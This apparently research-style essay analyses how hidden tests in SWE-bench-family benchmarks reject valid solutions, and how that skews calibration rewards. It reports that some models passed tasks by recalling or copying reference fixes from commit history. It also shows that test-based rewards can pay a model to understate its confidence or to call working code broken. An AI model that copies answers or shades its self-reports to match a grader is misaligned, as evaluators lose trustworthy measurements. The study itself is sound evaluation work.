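`TfidfVectorizer`, a class in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, turns documents into a table of word weights. One of its methods accepts a parameter called `copy`, but a user noticed that the method ignores it and always uses `copy=False`. The user's report consists of links to the two relevant lines, a remark that the code never uses the parameter, and the question "Is there anything I am missing?" The user doesn't ask for any change.

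OpenAI used this task to show why the original SWE-bench needed screening, and pointed out that an agent must first decide whether the behavior is intended or a bug. There are at least three reasonable readings:

- The behavior is intended. If the method works on a table that it has just built itself, copying that table would only waste memory. The code can stay as it is, perhaps with a clearer note in the documentation.
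- The parameter should work. Callers can set `copy`, so the method should use the value they choose. This takes a change to one line.
- The parameter should go. Since it does nothing, the project should deprecate it, which means accepting it for now but warning users that a later version will remove it.

The maintainers deprecated the `copy` parameter. The hidden test calls the method with `copy=True` and passes only if the call produces a `DeprecationWarning`. A model that made the parameter work instead would fail the test, because its code gives no warning.

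The warning must also contain a particular message saying that the parameter is unused, has been deprecated since version 0.22 and will disappear in 0.24. Contributors agreed on this wording in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see. A careful solver might work out the version numbers from the project's other deprecations, but not the phrasing. OpenAI concluded that the task would be nearly impossible to solve.

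This task has two defects: the issue doesn't ask for deprecation, and the test accepts only a particular warning message. Either defect alone could cause a failure, because a model might make the parameter work instead of deprecating it, or deprecate it with a message of its own. The pandas task about `read_json` has only the second defect, because the user who opened that issue had proposed deprecation.

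### Three issues and one description: sympy-18199

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the root 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, a is 289 (17 × 17), n is 5 and p is 17. Both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0, so the function should return 0. The report is clear, and a solver can fix the bug by including 0 whenever p divides a.

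One task in SWE-bench Verified describes a bug in the function `nthroot_mod`. The pull request that fixed the bug also resolved two other issues with the function. According to its summary, `nthroot_mod` now supports composite moduli, which are products of smaller numbers, such as 15. The task description comes from only one of the three issues, but the tests come from the whole pull request. OpenAI audited the benchmark and found that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

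Nothing in the description suggests that the modulus can be composite. Its only example uses a prime, and it calls the modulus p, a letter mathematicians usually reserve for primes. Supporting composite moduli is also a different mathematical problem, because x² = 1 has at most two roots modulo a prime but four modulo 15 (1, 4, 11 and 14).

The scikit-learn report is ambiguous. The SymPy report is clear but covers only part of what the tests check, so reading it more carefully would not help. To pass, a solver would have to do more than the user asked for or remember the original pull request.

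### What the likeliest reading earns

Suppose an issue has three reasonable readings. Competent developers would choose reading A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The hidden tests encode B, because the contributor who fixed the issue happened to read it that way. A model correctly implements whichever reading it chooses, then gives a probability of 0.9 that its solution works.

| Reading the model implements | Share of developers who would choose it | Label | Brier score for 0.9 |
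|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 0.01 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.81 |

Reading A is the sensible choice because it is the most likely to be what the user wanted. But a model that chooses A gets a label of 0, and a penalty under the reward that Damani and colleagues used, no matter how well it does the work or how often it tries. If valid solutions are divided among the readings in the same proportions as developers' choices, the tests reject 70% of them.

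On this task, a less consistent solver does better. A solver that picks a reading at random in those proportions has about a 94% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.7⁸), while one that always picks A has no chance.

Over many tasks, a model does best by choosing the most likely reading. Suppose every task has three readings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tests encode each reading as often as developers would choose it. A model that always takes the most likely reading passes 50% of the tasks, while one that picks readings at random with those probabilities passes 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The first model still receives a false failure on half the tasks, even though all its solutions are valid.

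If an issue can mean A or B and the model implements A, its most accurate report would be "this works if the issue means A". It can still be uncertain whether the code does what A requires and whether the tests encode A. If the model is 95% sure of the code and 50% sure of the reading, the chance that the tests pass is about 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.48. The label records only the combined outcome, so if the tests encode B, a correct implementation of A and a broken implementation of B both get a 0. A user would learn more from getting the reading and the 95% separately, because someone who wanted B could then say so.

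The same uncertainty can affect solutions labelled as passing. In matplotlib-25311, a task from a plotting library, a user could not save a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects, because one attached object, the canvas, cannot be stored. One solution that passed the hidden tests drops the canvas when saving and leaves it empty after loading, which is common practice. With the reference fix, the canvas is still accessible after loading. It is unclear from the issue which behaviour the user needs. Wang and colleagues compared the solution with the reference fix and could not decide whether it was correct.

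### Mismatches between issues and pull requests

In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) traced many such gaps to the way benchmark builders pair issues with pull requests. They read the issue, the pull request and the surrounding discussion for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found a mismatch in 68 of them (13.6%). They sorted the mismatches into five patterns, and some tasks show more than one.

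| Pattern | Tasks | What went wrong | Effect on valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope creep | 22 | The pull request does more than the issue asks | Fail if the tests check the extra work |
| Incomplete specification | 18 | People added or changed details in later discussion | Fail if the tests depend on those details |
| Unspecified literal | 1 | The tests require exact text that the issue does not give | Fail unless the text matches |
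| Defective pull request | 30 | The reference fix was incomplete or introduced a bug | May fail if the tests expect the faulty behavior |
| Follow-up pull request | 3 | An earlier change had already done part of the work | The task becomes easier |

Underspecified tasks make up only part of the 13.6%, and the largest group consists of faulty reference fixes. Scope creep, incomplete specification and unspecified literals together affect 35 to 41 tasks, or about 7% to 8% of the benchmark. Even for these tasks, Wang and colleagues did not run alternative solutions to see whether the tests reject them.

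In 12 of the 22 tasks with scope creep, as in the SymPy case, the pull request resolved several issues but the description gives only one. Another example is sphinx-10614, a task from a documentation generator, where the pull request closed three issues.

Wang and colleagues relied mainly on maintainers' comments to identify incomplete specifications. They counted an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked the reporter for code that reproduces the problem, the actual behavior or the expected behavior. They reasoned that a model would probably struggle with a description that a maintainer could not understand. In sympy-20916, the user described wrongly formatted output and supplied code containing the key information only when a maintainer asked for it. The model sees the original description without that code.

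This standard is more objective than asking annotators whether a description seems clear, but it probably misses many ambiguous issues. A maintainer who settles on one reading and starts coding will not ask for clarification, even if other developers would have read the issue differently. Wang and colleagues also counted six tasks in which the pull request addresses a new problem that came up in later discussion. A model that follows the original description in these tasks may be solving the wrong problem.

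Mismatches are much more common in SWE-Gym, which nobody screened this way. Two annotators found them in 1,080 of its 2,438 tasks (44.3%) and agreed closely on which tasks had one (kappa 0.91).

| Pattern | SWE-Gym | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scope creep | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Incomplete specification | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Unspecified literal | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| Defective pull request | 6.2% | 6.0% |

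Wang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the human screening of SWE-bench Verified. The pattern fits that explanation, because reviewers can spot a missing requirement by comparing the description with the tests, but they usually have to look at later pull requests to discover that the reference fix was faulty.

The most extreme mismatch they describe is dvc-4872. The pull request fixes issue 4504, but an accidental GitHub link paired it with issue 4796. No reading of the description would lead a solver to the behavior the tests check.

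Mismatched tasks are also harder to pass. Of the 34 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 131 agents had solved, 14 (41.2%) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Tests that reject valid solutions would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that they do, because some of the 14 tasks may have defective pull requests or may simply be difficult.

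Wang and colleagues also built a checker, PAIChecker, from several language-model agents. Three of them look for different patterns of mismatch, mostly by comparing the text of the issue with that of the pull request. A coordinator drops labels that the evidence does not support and can flag mismatches outside the five patterns. The last agent checks the remaining labels against the code. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, PAIChecker agreed with the human annotators 92% of the time on whether a SWE-Gym task was mismatched.

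### Ambiguity in tasks written from scratch

Writing new tasks avoids badly paired issues and pull requests, but the descriptions can still be ambiguous. The 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, were written from scratch, with tests meant to accept any implementation of the requested behavior. Yao and colleagues nevertheless classified 29 of the descriptions (25.7%) as underspecified.

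Yao and colleagues came across these gaps while writing extra tests to catch wrong solutions that had passed the original ones. The reference solution had to pass every extra test. When a model's solution failed one, they had to decide whether the solution or the description was at fault. If the description stated the requirement, they blamed the solution, however many models had failed. If it didn't, they counted how many models had "skipped" the requirement, meaning that most of the model's solutions that passed the original tests failed the extra one. If more than half of the models had skipped it, they called the requirement ambiguous and blamed the description. They classed a task as underspecified if it had at least one ambiguous requirement.

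One example is a task for Textual, a library for building text terminal interfaces. It asks for a log window that stops following new entries when the user scrolls away from the end, and for a flag named `is_following_end`. The description doesn't say whether the flag should be true whenever the window shows the end of the log, or only when automatic scrolling is also on. The reference solution uses the second reading, but all 30 solutions that Yao and colleagues examined use the first.

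Another task requires Updo, a monitoring tool, to report that a service has recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row. The description doesn't specify whether the report should show the completed count or the counter after it has reset to zero. With the number set to two, the reference solution reports 0, but all seven examined solutions reported 2.

The 29 descriptions did not cause false negatives on DeepSWE, because the official tests don't check the ambiguous requirements. False negatives could arise if someone strengthened the tests to match the reference solution's behavior. All 30 Textual solutions would then fail, although each follows a reasonable reading of the description. The task's author may have trouble noticing the ambiguity, since they already know what they meant.

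The figure of 29 could be too high. Yao and colleagues note that models may understand an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because test-based rewards give no credit for behavior the tests do not check and because many agents are told to keep their changes small. Several models may also misread a clear description in the same way.

It could also be too low, because the rule's result depends on which reading the reference solution follows, even when the description is equally ambiguous. In the example of readings A, B and C, suppose half of the models implement A, 30% B and 20% C. If the reference solution follows B, 70% of the models skip the requirement, and the rule attributes the failures to the description. If the reference solution follows A, exactly half skip the requirement. The rule's threshold is more than half, so it counts the description as clear and the solutions that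 follow B or C as wrong.

### One gap or two?

Whether the tests or the description are at fault is partly a matter of wording. In footnotes to its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI says it now calls wide tests, the category that included the SymPy task, "underspecified prompts", and narrow tests "overly strict tests". Even the new definition of overly strict tests depends on the description, because it refers to implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify.

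For the label, an underspecified description and overly strict tests are the same problem, because in both cases the tests check something that the task does not require. Changing either the tests or the description could fix it. In the 2024 screening of SWE-bench, OpenAI reported that 38.3% of tasks had underspecified descriptions, 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 68.3% had some serious problem. So at least 31.1% had both faults, which is about four-fifths of the tasks with underspecified descriptions. This probably overstates how often one annotator would find both, because OpenAI used the most severe of three annotators' ratings for each question.

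The distinction still matters for repairs. One can often loosen a test that requires an arbitrary name or message. Loosening the test doesn't work for scikit-learn-14520, because one reasonable reading is that the code should stay as it is. A test that accepted all three readings would pass on the original code, so it would no longer be a fail-to-pass test. Instead, the description would have to state which behavior the project wants.

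Ambiguity in a task description also affects what a model can truthfully say about its solution. A model that solves pylint-4551 with a different function name can say without qualification that its code works, because no user would care about the name. A model that fixes the bug described in sympy-18199 can say the same, provided it claims only to have fixed that bug. In scikit-learn-14520, a model that makes `copy` take effect has written a valid solution, so a label of 0 is still a false negative. But the maintainers wanted to remove the parameter, and they would not learn from "it works" that the model had kept it and made it functional. The model should also say it assumed that callers should be able to choose whether to copy.

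## How often hidden tests reject valid solutions

The tasks described so far had already been identified as faulty, so they show how hidden tests reject valid solutions but not how often. Headline figures from four audits, three by OpenAI and one by Aggarwal and Hu, range from 23% to 61%. Much of that range comes from differences in how the auditors chose tasks and what they counted as a fault.

All four audits count faulty tasks, and a task counts as faulty whether its tests reject every valid solution or only an unusual one. The share of faulty tasks can therefore differ greatly from the share of failure labels that are wrong. Aggarwal and Hu also regraded failed solutions, so their results can be used to estimate how many labels are wrong.

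### Screening the original SWE-bench

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. The developers rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. The developers did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study them. Each had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully.

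Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. By that measure, 38.3% of tasks had underspecified descriptions, 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 68.3% had some serious problem. OpenAI removed every task with a serious problem.

One objection from three developers was enough to flag a task, so OpenAI itself thought the filter was likely to be "overzealous". The 61.1% is the share of tasks where at least one developer objected to the tests. The average developer's rate could be anywhere from about 20%, if only one of the three objected each time, to 61%, if all three always agreed.

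Aggarwal and Hu found 112 tasks, or 6.6% of the sample, for which all three developers thought the tests were likely to reject valid solutions and none saw a serious problem with the issue text or anything else. This count leaves out tasks whose descriptions were also unclear, and many tasks had both faults. The share of tasks whose tests all three would have called unfair must therefore be above 6.6%, and it is probably well below 61.1%.

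GPT-4o's results are some evidence that the faults had lowered models' scores. With the best open-source scaffold (the software that lets a model search and edit a repository), it solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that OpenAI chose from those that passed the screening.

Part of the gain could come from easier tasks. About 22% of the original tasks would take a developer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of the Verified ones, so OpenAI compared tasks of the same estimated difficulty. Scores still rose within the difficulty bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. They did not rise this way on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset whose builders chose easier tasks without removing the unfair ones.

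The removed tasks were not all impossible. Suppose GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks that survived, which made up 31.7% of the sample, and 16% of the tasks overall. Then it solved a share x of the removed tasks, where

0.317 × 0.332 + 0.683 × x = 0.16

This gives x a value of about 8%. The calculation is rough because OpenAI ran each scaffold only once and favored harder tasks when choosing the final 500. Still, solutions evidently passed on some of the tasks that the developers objected to.

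### Tasks that a strong model kept failing

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks. Another team then checked every problem they reported, whereas in 2024 one engineer's objection had been enough to rule out a task.

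The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Narrow tests affected 49 tasks (35.5%), wide tests affected 26 (18.8%), and another 7 (5.1%) had faults that fitted neither group. Only the 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests clearly fit the definition of a false negative.

The 59.4% comes from an audit of tasks that a model failed, so it does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Wu and colleagues point out that a test that rejects most valid solutions makes models fail, so a sample of failed tasks will contain many such tests. They consider the audit informative about what goes wrong, but say that estimating the rate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample.

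The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If the reviewers were right about them, the true share is at least that high, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. A task that o3 solves every time can still have an overly specific test if o3 happens to make the same choices as the test's author. If 5% of those 362 tasks had such tests, the total would be 100 tasks, or 20%.

Even the minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated in 2025. All 82 tasks had also passed the 2024 screening, in which a serious rating from any one of three developers was enough to remove a task. So the screening missed a good number of faulty tasks even though it removed too many overall, perhaps because it is hard to think of other valid fixes while reading a test that looks reasonable.

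Some models pass these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI suspected that the fixes were in the model's training data. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task to try to get them to recall the task. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the reference fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. A model that can reproduce the reference fix can also use the function name or message that the tests require. A test's rejection rate will therefore be lower for models trained on the project's later code.

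### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. SWE-bench Pro tasks add written requirements and interface descriptions to the issue text, so there might be fewer cases like pylint-4551, where the solver wasn't told which function name to use.

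For the July audit, OpenAI first ran an automated filter that read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents with access to the repository investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task, forming a view from the description, tests and reference fix before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

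Both totals include tasks whose tests are too weak, which produce false positives rather than false negatives. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Without these tasks, the totals are 24.7% and 23.3%. The reviews therefore disagreed mainly about weak tests, and both found that just under a quarter of the tasks had a fault that could make a valid solution fail. This subtraction treats each task as having one main fault, although the engineers often named several.

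Some of these tasks have descriptions that contradict their hidden tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the description of one task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, asks for a single space while the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the description exactly will fail.

The figures could be too low, because the reviews did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter passed, and any faults there went uncounted. They could also be too high, because reviewers who know that a filter has flagged a task and can read its reasons may agree too readily. Aggarwal and Hu also mention a corrected version of the benchmark, whose builders collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. Those 75 are 10% of the public tasks, but the count includes only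 faults that somebody had reported.

Here too, models can pass faulty tasks. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 144 failures. The agent review found 170 broken tasks, not counting those whose main fault was weak tests, so the best model must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have guessed the required detail or inferred it from the repository. Copying the reference fix also lets a model pass even the strictest test. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history.

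### Two models read every task

Reviews by teams of engineers are too expensive to repeat for every benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models instead and flagged a task when both gave it one of the two worst scores on a four-point scale.

Aggarwal and Hu tested how reliable the flags were on tasks already known to be faulty or sound. The faulty tasks were the 112 on which OpenAI's three developers had agreed and the 75 from SWE-bench Pro with narrow tests that needed repair. The sound tasks were 157 from SWE-bench Verified. All three developers had rated the tests for these tasks as fine, and at least 90% of the 30 best submissions had solved each one, with code that differed from one submission to the next. Aggarwal and Hu adjusted their instructions on 138 of the 344 tasks and then scored the other 206 once.

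Across the 206 tasks, when both models had to agree, they flagged 100 of the 112 faulty tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%). They caught 97% of the faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench but only 78% of those from SWE-bench Pro, where the specifications are longer and cover more of what the tests check. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the sound tasks, so requiring agreement removed most of the false flags.

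The method flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The share may be higher in unscreened training data. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged had a test that rejects correct fixes.

Correcting for the errors measured in the validation would hardly change the 23%. If f is the true share of faulty tasks, the models should flag 0.89 × f of the benchmark correctly and 0.04 × (1 − f) by mistake. Setting the sum to 23% gives an f of about 22%. But the correction relies on error rates that Aggarwal and Hu measured on clear cases. A real benchmark has many borderline tasks, and nobody knows how often the models are wrong about them. For SWE-bench Pro, Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks they knew to be sound, so the rate of false flags there is unknown.

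The 23% also depends on the models having no access to the repository and on their strict standard, which flags a task if its tests would reject even one rare but reasonable fix. Only 39 of the 117 flagged tasks received the worst score, which is for tests that check how the fix was written. That is 8% of SWE-bench Verified, within Epoch AI's range, although Epoch AI also counted other kinds of fault. On SWE-bench Pro, 115 tasks, or 16%, received the worst score.

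If the flags are right, models should do much worse on flagged tasks, and they do, even among tasks of similar difficulty. The table measures difficulty by OpenAI's 2024 estimates of how long each fix would take a developer. The last two columns show the average share of the 30 best submissions that solved a task.

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Flagged | Solved, flagged tasks | Solved, other tasks |
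|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

Harder tasks are flagged more often, probably because larger changes leave more details unspecified. But within each row, the solve rate for flagged tasks was more than 50 percentage points lower than for unflagged ones. This is consistent with the tests rejecting valid solutions, but also with the two models flagging tasks that are hard for another reason, such as a requirement that is fair but easy to overlook.

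### Loosening the tests and regrading the failures

To distinguish between these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu went back to solutions that had already failed. If a test wrongly requires one detail, some of those solutions should pass a version of the test without that requirement.

They started with the published solutions from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They kept a failed solution only if it failed at least one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass test, because a solution that breaks existing behavior has other problems. Failed solutions to flagged tasks seldom broke existing behavior, as 90% of 2,434 met this condition, compared with 51% of 812 on tasks that neither model had flagged.

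This left 2,186 failed solutions to 108 flagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests for each task. It saw the description, the tests, the reference fix and the two models' explanations of what was wrong, but none of the failed solutions. It was told to loosen only what the description leaves open, for example by checking the type of an exception instead of its exact error message, and to decline if it thought the tests were fair.

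A loosened test counted only if the original code still failed it, the reference fix passed it, and solutions that had passed the original tests still passed. Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid versions for 93 of the 108 tasks and declined the other 15. When Aggarwal and Hu reran the failed solutions against the loosened tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 (61%) passed.

Loosening any test lets more solutions pass, including wrong ones, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen the requirement that a correct but differently written fix would be most likely to miss. Of 417 solutions that had failed the original tests, 120 (29%) passed the loosened ones.

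Most of those 120 came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of the solutions and found that in four of these tasks, the solutions fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the removed requirement had covered. So the original tests had mostly rejected them correctly. On the other 74 control tasks, only 8% of the solutions that failed the original tests passed the modified ones.

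They also gave both groups the same instructions, without any explanations of faults and with permission to decline.

| Tasks | Instructions to Claude Opus 5.5 | Tasks with loosened tests | Failed solutions that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Loosen if needed, with explanations of the fault | 93 | 61% |
| 108 flagged | Loosen if needed, no explanations | 82 | 49% |
| 79 not flagged | Loosen if needed, no explanations | 0 | 0% |
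| 79 not flagged | Must loosen one requirement | 76 | 29% |

The contrast between 49% and 0% is weaker evidence than it appears, because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two models that had flagged the tasks. When it declined to change any test in the control group, it was partly repeating its earlier judgement. The forced control is more informative because it did not depend on that judgement.

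The 61% is an upper bound on the share of these solutions that were valid. A solution that passes a loosened test may still be wrong in a part the test no longer checks, and a test can be loosened more than the description justifies, as the pylint-4661 test was. Aggarwal and Hu read only a small sample of the solutions that changed from failing to passing.

The forced control allows a crude correction. If loosening also let through wrong solutions at a rate of 29% on the flagged tasks, 32 of the 61 percentage points would remain, or about 700 solutions. This probably corrects too much, since removing a fair requirement should admit more wrong code than removing an arbitrary one. The number of valid solutions among the 2,186 is therefore plausibly between about 700 and 1,331.

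The count of 1,331 may miss some wrongly rejected solutions in the benchmark as a whole. Aggarwal and Hu did not regrade the 248 other failures on flagged tasks. They also excluded the 87 tasks that only one model had flagged, since they had used those tasks to develop the instructions for loosening tests, and they counted all failures on the 15 declined tasks as correct rejections.

Even so, the possible effect on rankings is large. If every solution that changed from failing to passing counted as a success, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45. The first and thirtieth submissions were originally only 43 tasks apart. Twenty-eight of the 30 would change rank, and the third-place submission would move to first. In the forced control, each submission gained only 2 to 6 tasks.

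### How many failure labels are wrong

On the SWE-bench Verified tasks that both models or neither model flagged, the 30 submissions failed 2,434 + 812 = 3,246 times. As a rough estimate, up to 1,331 of those failures (41%) may be false negatives. With the lower figure of 700, the share is 22%.

The same tests produce very different percentages depending on the question asked. Only the first row of the table includes the 87 disputed tasks. The table's figures for solutions assume that every passing solution was valid, which is generous because some wrong solutions pass.

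| Question | Answer for SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| What share of tasks have tests that reject some valid solution? | 23% (117 of 500) |
| What share of all labels are false negatives? | Up to 11% (1,331 of 12,390) |
| What share of valid solutions do the tests reject? | Up to 13% (1,331 of 10,475) |
| What share of failure labels are false negatives? | Up to 41% (1,331 of 3,246) |

The third row is the average rejection rate over the valid solutions in these submissions. The rate varies widely between tasks because false negatives are concentrated in the flagged tasks, where the tests rejected up to 1,331 of 2,407 valid solutions, or 55%. Some tasks are much worse than that. Among the flagged tasks that none of the 30 submissions had solved, 73% of the regraded failures passed the loosened tests, so any valid solution among them had received a 0.

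VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the company Datacurve had audited SWE-bench Pro's hidden tests. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, had 10 model configurations attempt each one three times, and had a language model judge whether each solution solved the problem. The hidden tests rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. On DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

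The 24% is in line with the larger share of flagged tasks on SWE-bench Pro, but it is weak evidence. The sample has only 30 tasks, so a few very strict ones can account for most of the rejections, and the verdicts come from one model's judgment of the code. Datacurve also built DeepSWE, so it had an interest in the comparison.

The lowest estimate, one issue in 27 (3.7%), comes from METR's review of failed solutions. With so few issues, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 22 of the 95 tasks from METR's three projects, the same 23% as in the whole benchmark, so the choice of projects does not explain why METR's estimate is lower. Part of the reason may be the maintainers' high standard for merging, which even many of the reference fixes did not meet.

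The strength of the models matters too. Let v be the share of a model's solutions that are valid and r the rejection rate, and suppose that every invalid solution fails. Out of all solutions, v × r are valid and rejected, and 1 − v are invalid and rejected. The share of failure labels that are false negatives is then

v × r / (v × r + 1 − v)

The table shows the result for a rejection rate of 13%, the upper figure for SWE-bench Verified.

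| Share of the model's solutions that are valid | Share of its failure labels that are false negatives |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 85% | 42% |
| 95% | 71% |

The 30 submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied are close to the 85% row. Of METR's five models, the weakest passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and the strongest on 63. If the tests reject 13% of valid solutions, the formula implies that about 7% of the weakest model's failures and 29% of the strongest model's are false negatives. METR's figure of 3.7% is lower than both, but its sample is small enough that a true share of 7% or more would not be surprising.

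Most of a weak model's failures are real, so the hidden tests can be a fairly good check on whether its code is broken. As models improve, they write less broken code, but the tests still reject valid solutions at the same rate. For a model whose solutions are valid 95% of the time, most failure labels would be wrong.

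## What a truthful prediction earns when the label is wrong

A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating the true chance of the event being scored. When hidden tests decide the label, that event is passing the tests, which is not quite the same as the solution being valid. Because the tests can reject working code, a model that states the true chance that its code works can score worse than one that understates it.

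Let p be the probability that a solution is valid, given everything the model knows about it. Let f be the task's rejection rate. Assume for now that invalid solutions never pass. A solution then gets a pass label only if it is valid and the tests accept it, which happens with probability

s = p(1 − f)

If the model states a probability q, its Brier score is (1 − q)² when the label is a pass and q² when it is a failure. The expected score is

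s(1 − q)² + (1 − s)q² = (q − s)² + s(1 − s)

The last term does not depend on q, so the best report is q = s. Any other report adds the square of its distance from s.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that its solution is valid, and the tests reject 30% of valid solutions to the task. The solution will be labelled a pass with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
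|---|---|
| 0.63, the chance of a pass label | 0.233 |
| 0.50, a shrug | 0.250 |
| 0.90, the chance that the code works | 0.306 |

A truthful report of 0.9 scores worse than an uninformative report of 0.5 if hidden tests reject more than about 22% of working solutions.

The truthful report is too high by p − s = pf, the probability of a false negative, which adds (pf)² to its penalty. This is small when rejection is rare. At p = 0.9, the added penalty is 0.008 for a rejection rate of 10%, 0.073 for 30% and 0.245 for 55%.

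Wrong labels also worsen the score of a model that predicts the test results as well as possible. With accurate labels, a truthful prediction of 0.9 scores 0.09 on average. If the tests reject 30% of correct solutions, the same prediction scores 0.306, and even the best prediction of the test result scores 0.233, because the label is harder to predict. About two-thirds of the rise from 0.09 to 0.306 is unavoidable, and the rest comes from predicting whether the code is correct instead of whether it will pass.

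Other scoring rules have the same problem. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) shows that any strictly proper rule, meaning one with a single best report, leads a model trained on wrong labels towards the probability of the recorded label, not the true one. The reward that Damani and colleagues used, the label minus the Brier score, has the same best report for a given solution, because the stated confidence affects only the Brier score. In the example, the truthful report earns an average of 0.32 under that reward, and a report of 0.63 earns 0.40.

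The size of the penalty depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so it has no upper limit. If a model is 99% sure its code works and the tests reject 30% of working code, the truthful report has an average penalty of 1.42 under this rule, while the lowest average penalty any report could get is 0.62. Under the Brier score, the figures are 0.30 and 0.21.

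*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) works through a similar case, in which the recorded outcomes of world events are sometimes wrong. If 5% of outcomes are flipped at random and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who states the true probability but never goes below 9% or above 91% gets a better logarithmic score than one who always states the true probability. The gain is small (0.545 against 0.550, where lower is better), partly because few questions have a true probability close to 0 or 1. A strong coding model would lose more by stating true probabilities, since it should often be nearly certain.

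### When "it works" stops paying

Many self-assessments are a plain "it works" or "it does not work". Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 if its statement matches the label and 0 otherwise. "It works" then earns p(1 − f) on average, and "it does not work" earns 1 − p(1 − f). The claim of success pays more only while p(1 − f) is above one half, or

f < 1 − 1/(2p)

At p = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the truthful statement earns 0.63 and the other earns 0.37. At f = 0.5, they earn 0.45 and 0.55, so a model that is 90% sure its code works does better by calling it broken.

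| Probability that the solution is valid | Rejection rate above which "it does not work" pays more |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

When a model estimates that its code is probably broken, predicting truthfully doesn't conflict with matching the label, because false negatives only make "it does not work" more likely to match.

Yes-or-no predictions are therefore less sensitive to false rejections than probabilities are. Any false rejection rate above zero shifts the best probability, but the best yes-or-no prediction changes only when the rate reaches the threshold. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves more generally that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones, as long as the noise never changes which label is more likely.

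On ordinary tasks, hidden tests probably meet this condition for a model that is fairly sure of its code, but they may not on tasks whose tests look overly specific. The tests rejected up to 55% of valid solutions to the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which is above the threshold for every value of p. With the lower estimate of 700 wrongly rejected solutions, the rate is about 39%, and a model that is at least 83% sure of its code would still earn more by predicting "it works".

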